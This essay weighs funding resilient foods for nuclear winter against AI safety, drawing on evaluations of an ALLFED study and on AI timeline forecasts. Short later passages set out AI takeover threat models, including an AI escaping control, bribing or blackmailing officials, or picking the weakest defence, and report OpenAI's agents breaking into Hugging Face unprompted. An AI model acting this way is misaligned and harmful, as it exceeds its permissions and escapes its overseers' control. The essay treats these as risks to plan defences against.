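The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research, published three evaluations of the food study in May 2023, along with a summary by Taylor (2023), *Evaluation Summary and Metrics*. The cost-effectiveness analyst Alex Bates gave the study an overall rating of 40 out of 100, Janzwood gave it 65, and Anca Hanea, who studies expert judgement at the University of Melbourne, gave it 80. Janzwood did not consider himself qualified to rate the study's methods.

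The survey is a weakness. ALLFED, which would benefit from more money for resilient foods, sent it to 32 researchers. Eight replied, including two of the study's authors, and four of the eight were affiliated with ALLFED. The S model draws directly from the answers, so its estimates of long-run loss come from eight people. The paper acknowledges this and says ALLFED's members are likely to overestimate both the damage from nuclear war and the value of resilient foods.

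The E inputs are not a truly independent check. *Evaluation 1 of "Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes"* (Bates, 2023) called them in effect a second survey with one respondent, who was also an author. *Authors' response to Unjournal evaluations* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2023) replied that Sandberg had not seen the S inputs, but accepted that well-known early estimates may have influenced everyone in such a small field. Janzwood, who disclosed that Sandberg was a friend, thought some self-advocacy is hard to avoid because the people who know a subject well enough to analyse it often work on it.

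The 42% is hard to reconcile with the rest of the model. At 0.6% a year, the chance of a full-scale nuclear war over a century is about 45%, so the expected loss is about 19% of long-run value. In the AI half of the model, total existential risk from every cause over the same century is 16%. The two measures are not identical, since a war could make the future worse without ruining it. Still, in the S model nuclear war is more than three times as great a threat to the future as AI, and few researchers in the field would agree. Sandberg's 7% gives a loss of about 2.8%, roughly half the AI figure.

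Toby Ord's estimate of a 0.1% existential risk from nuclear war, combined with the model's probabilities of war, implies that a war would reduce the value of the future by about a quarter of one percent. If that figure and his 10% for AI replace the model's estimates and the rest of the hand calculation stays the same, the average dollar spent on foods is about 0.3 times as cost-effective as AI safety with S and 1.4 times with E.

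Foods come strikingly close to AI safety, given that AI is a hundred times the larger danger. But this also means that most of their reported lead depends on the indirect harm from a war, which Carl Shulman stressed. Food plans would do little about the hostility between the countries that had fought, which is one source of that harm.

The estimates for 10% shortfalls are even more doubtful. In the S model, these shortfalls contribute about as much as nuclear war, because they are expected to happen more often and the survey put the resulting loss of long-run value at 13%. Sandberg put it at 0.03%, over 400 times lower. Nothing in the historical record suggests that each past bad harvest reduced the value of the long-run future by an eighth. Regional nuclear war is more serious, but it is only one of the events in this category.

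### What $80 million would achieve

Bates found it "prima facie absurd" that about $86 million could remove some 40% of the impact of a full-scale nuclear war. He noted that the model seems to assume that knowledge of the foods spreads at little cost and that distribution networks survive. The authors conceded that their cost estimate was probably too low and said they had since raised it. They added that the money covers only work done before a disaster. People would still have to pay to produce the food afterwards, but the authors expect this to cost less than buying stored food at famine prices.

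If the same benefit cost ten times as much, the ratios for the whole programme would fall from 20 and 10 to about 2 and 1, which would still leave foods competitive. A lower estimate of the share averted would also reduce the ratios.

Bates also questioned the assumption of logarithmic returns. He argued that if the money pays for an invention, the early spending achieves nothing until the invention is complete. The authors answered that the programme contains separate steps and that the early research is cheap. They want to start by making sure that national leaders and journalists would learn about resilient foods quickly in a catastrophe, which costs little and could help even without further research.

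Their answer is persuasive for those first steps but less so for pilot plants, because half a plant may be worth nothing. A funder with $10 million should therefore ask which step the money would pay for. A high ratio is plausible if it pays for a plan that governments could use straight away, but the ratio could be close to zero if it pays for an eighth of a programme that nobody else will finish.

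Companies might develop some of these foods without donations, in which case donors could claim less of the credit. Bates argued that if resilient foods could compete on price during a 10% shortfall, their producers would make large profits, so investors should already want to develop them. Several companies make protein from gas or sugar from plant fibre, but the authors say these companies are not preparing for global catastrophes. Donations could pay for work that brings no profit in normal years, such as planning how to convert the companies' factories from fish feed to human food.

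Bates's more basic complaint was that the study compares resilient foods with AI safety rather than with doing nothing. A mediocre case for foods could look excellent beside a poor case for AI. The authors replied with a comparison that was not available when they published. They cited an estimate that Open Philanthropy's last dollar reduces existential risk at a rate of $200 trillion per world saved, and said that resilient foods were about 10,000 times as cost-effective. Their per-dollar figure implies about 40,000 times.

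This comparison is a reason to doubt the model. A large funder with many staff is unlikely to have overlooked an opportunity 10,000 times better than its own last grant. The hand calculation also puts AI safety at more than 300 times that benchmark, so both halves of the model seem too optimistic. The ratio between them is more believable than either figure, but only if both halves are too optimistic to a similar degree.

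Bates also objected that the study does not discount future costs and benefits, which he thought most economics editors would reject. The authors agreed that this deserved further work. The omission probably matters less here than in an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, because discounting would shrink the long-run value of both options. Discounting would also give more weight to lives saved soon, which would favor foods. The study's estimated cost of saving a life today is $0.20 to $400 for foods in a 10% shortfall and $16 to $12,000 for AI safety.

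He concluded, as quoted in *Unjournal's 1st eval is up*, that it would be "premature to reallocate funding" from AI risk on the strength of this study alone. The authors said they had never meant to argue for that. They chose AI safety as the comparison because many people consider AI the greatest existential risk, and they wanted to increase funding for foods without reducing it for AI safety.

### Harmful effects

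Governments might fear nuclear war less if they knew that people could survive a nuclear winter. Economists call it moral hazard when protection against a danger encourages people to risk it. The authors doubt that a leader deciding whether to launch would think much about food supplies in other countries, but they accept that governments might keep larger arsenals.

To estimate the moral hazard of food plans, they look at the response to the first predictions of nuclear winter in the 1980s. Those predictions raised the expected deaths from a nuclear war about tenfold, from hundreds of millions to billions. Arsenals then shrank by about 20% before the Cold War ended, and Mikhail Gorbachev named the predictions as one reason. They guess that these cuts reduced the damage a war could do by about 10%, because the least important weapons go first. A rise of roughly 1,000% in expected harm thus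 led to a 10% reduction in damage, a ratio of 0.01, so they conclude that moral hazard would cancel about 1% of the benefit of food plans. The S model uses 4% to allow for error, and the E model uses 0.4% because the Soviet Union was also running out of money.

One episode with several possible causes can't support a figure this precise. The conclusion that moral hazard is small is better supported, because moral hazard would have to be very large to matter. If food plans avert 30% of the loss from a war, they would have to make war 43% more likely to cancel the benefit. If they avert 20%, they would have to make it 25% more likely. Nothing about the 1980s suggests an effect of that size. A funder who also cares about the people killed in the war itself should accept a much smaller increase in the risk of war.

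Both models set moral hazard at zero for the loss of electricity and industry. People might do less to protect the grid if they knew of a backup plan, but terrorists who wanted to destroy civilisation might not attack if they expected it to survive.

The food study leaves out other ways either option could do harm because there is "no obvious reason why either would be more affected". Bates pointed out that both options could then be harmful, and the less harmful one would still come out ahead in the model. The possible harms also differ in kind. Some safety research makes AI more useful to its developers and could bring advanced AI sooner, whereas food plans could do harm mainly through moral hazard or by changing which societies recover. These risks may be about equal, as the study assumes, but it offers no evidence that they are.

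### Two catastrophes in separate universes

The model treats nuclear war and AI catastrophe as if they happened in what the paper calls "two separate universes". Denkenberger and colleagues told the evaluators that the two are linked in many ways. Armies might put AI in charge of nuclear weapons, for example, or a war might destroy the factories that make chips. They thought a proper treatment needed more space than the paper allowed.

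The tree gives a rough idea of how much this omission matters. If AI risk after a war is 10%, the gain from resilience falls by 10%. If there is a 12% chance that war comes before advanced AI, as with the S inputs over 20 years, the gain from today's safety research falls by up to 12%. These corrections nearly cancel, so a ratio of 20 would stay between about 18 and 21.

The link through time matters more, because the benefit of food plans is proportional to how long they stay useful. The authors acknowledge that advanced AI would end the plans' usefulness, either by destroying humanity or by providing much better ways to survive a catastrophe. Yet in the model, the plans stay useful for an average of 20 years with S and 75 with E, while AI risk is counted over a full century. If advanced AI arrived early, much of the plans' benefit would be lost.

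## Dividing money between the two when AI may be near

Food plans written in 2026 will be useful for about a year if advanced AI arrives at the end of 2027, and for about 24 years if it arrives in 2050. In 2026, forecasters gave dates that far apart, and a funder has to divide money without knowing which date is closer.

### When advanced AI might arrive

The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario. It forecasts milestones inside AI companies, such as the automated coder, the point at which a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write code. In April 2026, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) shortened their forecasts slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* and changed their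 method. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers, rather than the length of the coding tasks it can finish, because nobody knows what length would amount to automating the whole job.

The forecasts moved much further in November, after METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, published the results of an 11-week investigation at Anthropic. Since October 2025, the company's benchmark scores had grown about 1.9 times as fast as before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) concluded that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. Three months earlier, even the forecasters' most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of that happening so soon.

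They now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down, meaning roughly that a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028, a capability close to advanced AI as defined here.

This forecast depends heavily on one report about one company. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR said the true acceleration could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate real improvement. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. One of its founders acknowledged that this makes METR's work harder to check, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid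 slowdown calls, research group says*. Lifland and his co-authors published quickly and warned of possible modelling errors. Their methods gave dates for the superhuman researcher from February 2027 to mid-2028.

Other experts expect a much longer wait. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts of when most of its panel would agree that AGI exists. It defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance of this before 2100. If it happens by then, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047. Multiplying the experts' medians gives roughly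 a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 and 40% by 2050.

An AI company could automate its own research years before a majority of experts agreed that a product on sale beats professionals in every office job. That might explain a few years of the gap between the forecasts, but hardly two decades. The survey closed in May, before METR's report, and the panel seems to have underestimated short-term progress. The median expert expected AI to complete 3.4-hour coding tasks with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, but METR had already published a result of 3.1 hours for one model while the survey was still open. That is a reason to move the panel's dates earlier, though fast progress in coding doesn't mean AI will improve as quickly in every other occupation.

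Growiec and Prettner list forecasts of when AI will be able to do all economically valuable work, including 2032 from the forecasting site Metaculus, 2033 and 2040 from two models based on computing power, and 2047 from a survey of AI researchers. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviewed five groups of forecasters and found that all had shortened their estimates in recent years but none seemed especially reliable. The funder should therefore give some weight to such AI arriving within two years and some to it arriving after 2045.

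### How the years left change the comparison

The chance of full-scale nuclear war averages 0.6% a year in the S inputs of the food study. At that rate, the chance of at least one war in T years is 1 − 0.994^T. The table uses this as c, the probability of a global catastrophe before advanced AI, so c excludes every other kind of catastrophe. The other values come from the earlier example, where u is 5%, r_C is 15% and none of today's AI work carries over.

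| Years until advanced AI | c | Fall in long-run risk from halving u | Fall in long-run risk from a point off r_N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6% | 0.01 points | 0.99 points |
| 5 | 3.0% | 0.06 points | 0.97 points |
| 20 | 11.3% | 0.24 points | 0.89 points |

Halving u does almost four times as much good with 20 years left as with five, because food plans help only if the war comes while people still need them. Prevention is also worth less when less time is left. Reducing the yearly chance of war from 0.6% to 0.5% lowers c by 1.8 points over 20 years but by only 0.5 points over five.

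The yearly chance might change, however. If competition over AI tripled it to 1.8%, c would be 8.7% over five years, not far below the 20-year figure in the table. A funder who expects advanced AI soon, and unusually dangerous years just before it, should therefore not assume that there is too little time left for a war.

The value of c should also be averaged over the possible arrival dates, not calculated from the median date. Suppose there is a 60% chance that advanced AI arrives in two years and a 40% chance that it arrives in 24. The median is two years, which gives a c of 1.2%. Averaging c over both cases gives 6.1%, about five times as high. The late case accounts for nearly nine-tenths of the expected years in which food plans could be useful. So someone who thinks AI will probably arrive by 2028, but isn't sure, can still have a good reason to fund food plans.

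### Spending until the next dollars do equal good

Moving money to the field where an extra dollar does more good increases the total good done. As that field receives more money, its most cost-effective opportunities run out and each extra dollar does less good. Funders as a group should therefore keep moving money until the next dollar would do equal good in either field.

With logarithmic returns, the rule is simple. Let F be the total spent on resilient foods and A the total spent on AI safety. The next dollar does good in proportion to B_F/F in foods and B_A/A in AI safety, where each B measures how much good a given proportional increase in spending does. The two are equal when

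F/A = B_F/B_A

On the S inputs, the 100 millionth dollar spent on foods does six times as much good as a dollar spent on AI safety. Denkenberger and colleagues value the AI safety dollar at the point where that field has received $3 billion. The good done by another food dollar falls to a sixth as total food spending grows sixfold, so a dollar does equal good in either field when foods have received about $600 million. If advanced AI makes the food plans obsolete after five years instead of 20, they do a quarter as much good, and that point comes at about $150 million.

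These figures are illustrative. The table compares them with the result from the E inputs and with a version of the earlier hand calculation that uses Toby Ord's estimates of existential risk from nuclear war and AI. The AI side stays fixed throughout.

| Years the food plans stay useful | S inputs | E inputs | Hand calculation with Ord's risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | $600 million | $110 million | $5 million |
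| 5 | $150 million | $27 million | $1.4 million |
| 2 | $60 million | $11 million | $0.5 million |

Shortening the useful life of the plans from 20 years to two reduces the right amount to spend tenfold. Replacing the S estimates with Ord's reduces it more than a hundredfold. The funder's view of how much a nuclear war would harm the long-run future therefore matters more here than when advanced AI arrives.

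Shorter timelines also reduce the value of AI work in some ways. A new researcher who needs two years to become productive would be productive for 90% of a 20-year period but only 60% of a five-year one. The study also expects each new researcher to bring in others, and if five years is too short for that to happen, the effect of hiring would be divided by 2.3. Together, these two changes would cut the value of a dollar spent on hiring to about 29% of its value over 20 years.

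But other people also have less time to work on the problem, so a given amount of extra work is a larger share of the total. If the main AI safety funders continue at the 2026 rate of about $1.85 billion a year, their total since the start of 2025 will reach about $12 billion after five more years or $39 billion after 20. An extra dollar is therefore a 3.4 times larger share of the total if AI arrives in five years rather than 20. Multiplying 3.4 by 29% gives almost exactly 1, so the two effects cancel in this example and it is reasonable to leave the AI side fixed.

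AI projects vary widely around the average. A theory of alignment that needs ten years to mature is worth little if advanced AI arrives in three, while testing models or preparing for an incident could help within months. AI might also speed up the research. Anthropic's staff estimated in informal polls that its best unreleased model made them about 12 times as productive. METR called this very weak evidence, according to Infobae, but if even part of the speedup is real, safety researchers could do much of their work in the last year or two before advanced AI arrives. They would need computing power and access to the best models, and developers would be getting the same help from AI.

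Food projects also differ in how soon they produce results. Telling governments which foods they could produce without sunlight might take months, whereas building a pilot plant could take years. Denkenberger and colleagues recommend spending most of the food money within a few years, because a war could start at any time and the necessary experts already exist. Biofuel engineers, for example, know how to turn plant fibre into sugar, so a funder could invite them to apply for grants. If advanced AI may arrive soon, the case for spending early is even stronger for the quick projects but weaker for pilot plants.

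### How much money each already has

The food study put spending on AI safety at about $10 million a year. Since the whole food programme would cost roughly $100 million, mostly within a few years, the study concluded that foods should receive more than AI safety in the near term. AI safety funding is now about 185 times larger than the study assumed. If donors spread the $100 million for foods over three years, the yearly amount would be less than 2% of what AI safety receives each year.

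More money for AI safety makes the next dollar spent on it less valuable, which favours foods. The change since 2022 is smaller than it looks, because the study's main comparison already assumed that AI safety had received $3 billion. AI safety spending in 2025 and 2026 comes to about $2.4 billion, so at current rates it will pass $3 billion in 2027. Once AI safety has received $12 billion, the rule would give foods four times the amounts in the table. Food planners probably could not use that much, since the whole programme in the S model costs $80 million.

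Resilient foods have fewer donors. If spending on them has grown from under $1 million in 2022 to $20 million, the next dollar spent on them is 20 to 30 times as cost-effective as AI safety on the S inputs, not 400 times. Nuclear security still gets only about $30 million a year from philanthropists, which makes the remaining opportunities more valuable. Governments spend far more, but mostly on prevention. Biosecurity is harder to assess because Coefficient Giving counts it in the same budget as AI safety.

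AI safety could soon have much more funding. According to KSL, Anthropic plans to put 5% of its shares, which would be worth about $75 billion at the listing price, into a charitable fund. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe roughly estimated that the valuations of leading American AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year in intended giving. OpenAI's nonprofit foundation held shares worth about $130 billion in October 2025, when Taylor (2025) announced in *Built to benefit everyone* that the foundation would begin with a $25 billion commitment to health and "AI resilience".

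Little of this had reached safety work by the end of 2025. The OpenAI foundation gave away $7.5 million in 2024 and announced $40.5 million for 2025, for purposes such as AI literacy and mental health support for veterans (NDTV Profit, *OpenAI’s Foundation To Donate $40.5 Million In Grants to US Nonprofits*). Most of the giving by Anthropic's employees must wait until spring 2027, and charities will then need time to hire people and start projects. Much of the promised money will come too late if advanced AI arrives in 2027, though there will be plenty of time to spend it if AI arrives in 2045. A funder who can pay for AI work immediately is therefore most useful if AI arrives early, because the field will have received far less by then than was pledged.

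Food planning could also draw on money that would never go to AI safety. Governments and charities spend about $30 billion a year on humanitarian aid, according to the food study, and a 10% fall in the world's food supply would hurt the poor most. Aid donors therefore have their own reason to pay for it. The study also suggests that donors could finance preparations in return for a share of what a rich government saved in a disaster, and then spend the proceeds on AI safety. Such a contract would be hard to enforce after a nuclear war.

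### Projects that serve both aims

Some projects, such as DNA screening, reduce the risk from both near-term catastrophes and advanced AI. Power companies that can restart their grids after a cyberattack are better prepared for attacks by a hostile government or by an AI system that escapes control. Keeping AI out of nuclear command removes one route to accidental war and one to an AI takeover.

Such a project enters the formula twice. If it lowers c by d and r_N by a, then, ignoring a tiny interaction between the two effects,

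gain = d·[u + (1−u)·r_C − r_N] + a·[(1−c) + c·(1−u)·k]

Suppose a pandemic defence lowers c by 0.1 percentage points. With the values from the earlier example, where c is 10% and nothing carries over, this reduces long-run risk by about 0.009 points. If the defence also lowers AI risk, r_N, by 0.01 points, a tenth as much, long-run risk falls by about another 0.009 points, which doubles the project's value.

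These projects also lose less value if AI arrives early. With five years left instead of 20, the effect on c might shrink to a quarter, and a project with no other effect would lose three-quarters of its value. The pandemic defence would lose only about a third, because its effect on AI risk would be worth slightly more than before.

To avoid counting the same pandemic twice, the funder can count a pandemic that someone engineers with today's models under c, and one that occurs as part of an AI takeover under r_N.

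Founders Pledge's *Building global resilience to AI risks* argues for this kind of work. It describes three layers of defence: preventing the release of a dangerous AI system, stopping the system from gaining widespread power, and keeping the resulting global catastrophe from becoming existential. Most money goes to the first layer. Founders Pledge wants more work on raising the "takeover threshold", the level of ability an AI system would need to disempower humanity. Its suggestions include ways to shut down dangerous systems quickly, training for officials whom an AI might try to bribe or blackmail, and closing gaps in defences against pandemics and nuclear war.

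One of its arguments is that these measures help against many threats, so nobody has to predict how AI will go wrong. Another is that resilience should be easier than prevention, because countries and companies are racing to build AI and resilience can draw on existing crisis management. The first argument is stronger. Governments have run pandemic exercises for decades, but nobody has tested those methods against an opponent that can look for the weakest point. A superintelligence might respond to strong pandemic defenses by choosing another method of attack.

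A higher threshold also protects people only until AI systems surpass it. If AI improves steadily over ten years, a modest increase might give people a year or two to notice the danger and respond. If research speeds up as fast as Lifland and his co-authors predict, it might give them only weeks. The defences are more dependable against people who misuse AI, since even a well-equipped terrorist group is weaker than a superintelligence.

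*ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025) focuses on misuse. It argues that making individual AI systems safe will not be enough, because powerful AI makes dangerous technologies easier to build and some developers will release systems without safeguards. Techniques for making models safe can also help people make less safe ones. The best objection Nielsen considers is that society can control the dangerous steps, for example by screening DNA orders and restricting laboratory equipment. He expects this to work in the short term but doubts that institutions will keep up if AI abilities suddenly jump, which is a reason to build these defences early.

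The evidence on biology is suggestive but limited. Nielsen cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that retraining a freely available model to give far more help with pandemic pathogens cost only a few hundred dollars. This shows that people can remove safeguards cheaply, but not that an amateur with the retrained model could make and release a pathogen, which also takes laboratory skill.

The evidence on cyberattacks is more direct, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 without anyone misusing them. Few outsiders were ready to investigate, so money for incident response could make a visible difference. Founders Pledge gave $156,770 to the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, to study how the US government could detect and respond to such incidents. A funder with $10 million could pay for more than 60 grants of that size.

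However, much of the OpenAI foundation's $25 billion may go to the same kind of work, since Taylor describes AI resilience as protecting power grids, hospitals, banks and governments. The funder should look for projects the foundation is unlikely to support, such as independent investigations of OpenAI. Another candidate is diplomacy between the United States and China, which can lower both c and r_N.

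### Choosing without reliable estimates

When the estimates are this poor, spreading money across several layers of defence looks prudent. Denkenberger and colleagues go further, saying it is usually best to fund prevention, response and resilience equally. Suppose, as a simple model, that the probability that a disaster gets past layer i is proportional to s_i^(−b_i), where s_i is the money spent on the layer and b_i measures how strongly spending reduces that probability. Total risk is the product of these probabilities, and it is lowest when each layer receives money in proportion to its b. Equal shares are therefore best only if b is the same for every layer.

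Actual spending on nuclear risk is very uneven. According to the study, one American agency was due to receive $2 billion for non-proliferation in 2021, against less than $1 million in total for resilient foods. For that split to be right, risk would have to be at least 2,000 times as responsive to spending on non-proliferation as to spending on food planning. Even someone who thinks prevention is much more promising should find that hard to believe. A small funder helps most by adding to the most underfunded layer.

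A small grant can also be worth making for what the funder learns from it. Suppose a funder with $10 million thinks food plans have a 20% chance of doing 10 units of good per $1 million and an 80% chance of doing 0.5, while AI safety reliably does 3. Food plans average 2.4 units, so the funder would spend everything on AI safety and do 30 units of good. If a $1 million study could first reveal the true value of food plans, the funder would spend the remaining $9 million on food plans if the value was 10 and on AI safety if it was 0.5, for an average of 39.6 units. The study would be worth buying for up to about $3.2 million.

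An exercise with a food ministry could show whether officials would use the plans, and a pilot plant could show what the food would cost, but no experiment can measure how a nuclear war would affect the next thousand years. Some useful tests would cost almost nothing, such as rerunning the food study's simulation with a minimum size for the AI safety field, or repeating its survey with researchers who have no connection to ALLFED. Since AI may be close, the funder should prefer tests that finish in months, because a three-year study might finish too late to be useful.

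By the end of 2027, everyone will know, without any grant, whether the most aggressive AI forecasts were right. A funder who gives money every year can use this when deciding what to pay for first. Putting off an AI grant by a year wastes most of its value if advanced AI arrives in 18 months, while putting off a large food programme by a year loses about a twentieth of its useful life if advanced AI arrives in 20 years. This favours funding urgent AI work and the cheap first steps on food now, and waiting a year before paying for pilot plants. There is a 0.6% chance that the war comes before the year is up, and someone who trusts the S inputs would consider that risk too high.

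### Whether anyone can predict the long-run effects

A deeper objection is that nobody can know whether either kind of work makes the distant future better. Philosophers call this cluelessness. In its simple form, the problem is that every action has countless unforeseeable consequences. For example, sending one email could change who meets whom, and so who is born. The usual reply is that these consequences are as likely to be good as bad, so they cancel out when we estimate an action's average effect. Denkenberger and colleagues accept this reply.

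It doesn't work for complex cluelessness, where there are reasons to expect large effects in both directions and no good way to weigh them. Food plans might save civilisation or help a harsher government survive the war. Safety research might prevent a disaster, or it might speed up AI development by making AI more useful. Nielsen thinks much alignment work speeds up development in this way. The food study acknowledges the problem but assumes that neither option is more likely than the other to do harm.

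The comparison depends on how likely each project is to help rather than harm. Suppose a project has a probability p of helping and otherwise does an equal amount of harm. Its average effect is then 2p − 1 times its full benefit, which is 80% of that benefit when p is 90% and only 20% when p is 60%. If the funder is 90% sure that food plans help and 60% sure that a certain kind of safety research does, the comparison shifts by a factor of four in favour of food plans. It would shift towards the research if the funder were more confident in that instead, so the funder should estimate p for each project before comparing their benefits.

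Someone who is truly clueless would say that no single value of p is justified, perhaps only a range from 40% to 60%. In that case the calculation can't show whether the project is worth funding. Keeping the $10 million doesn't solve the problem, because that also has unpredictable long-run effects. The funder could look for projects that seem good across the whole range of plausible assumptions. A printed food plan seems less likely to backfire than research that also makes AI more capable.

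The food study also discusses the philosopher Christian Tarsney's worry that, over millions of years, rare, unforeseeable events might wipe out whatever we achieve now. If such events happen once every 1,000 years on average, a gain made today lasts about 1,000 years on average rather than billions. This greatly reduces the value of saving civilisation from either danger but, like Thorstad's argument, hardly changes how to divide the money. Denkenberger and colleagues suggest modelling the benefits over less than 1,000 years, where predictions are slightly less unreliable.

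### Counting only people alive today

A funder who distrusts all long-run estimates can compare the two by the cost of saving a life in the present generation. In the food study, the estimated cost per life is at most $400 for foods in a 10% shortfall and $16 to $12,000 for AI safety. GiveWell's estimate for global health programmes is $900 to $7,000. On these figures, both fields deserve more money even from someone who gives no weight to future generations.

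The AI range can be checked against the earlier hand calculation, in which $10 million of safety research removed about 0.0018 percentage points of AI risk. If an AI catastrophe would kill nine billion people, that saves about 160,000 lives on average, at roughly $60 each. The field is now more than twice as large as the study assumed, which raises the cost to about $140 per life. This is still cheap, but it depends on the study's untested assumption about how much extra research helps.

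Food plans look cost-effective even under pessimistic assumptions. Suppose advanced AI arrives in five years, a full-scale nuclear war would otherwise starve five billion people, and an $80 million programme would save only one in a thousand of them. If the chance of war in those five years is 3%, the programme saves 150,000 lives on average, at about $530 each. If AI is only one year away, the cost rises to about $2,700 per life, which is within GiveWell's range. People would still have to pay to produce the food after the war, and the programme would save lives only if its plans were used.

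Counting only present lives favours catastrophe mitigation much more than counting long-run risk does. On Ord's estimates, the expected loss to the long-run future from a nuclear war is less than 1% of the loss from an AI catastrophe, because civilisation would nearly always recover from the war. But a war that killed five billion people would kill more than half as many people as an AI catastrophe that killed everyone. Switching from long-run risk to present lives therefore multiplies the importance of a nuclear war relative to an AI catastrophe by about 250, a much larger change than any of the timeline forecasts would justify.
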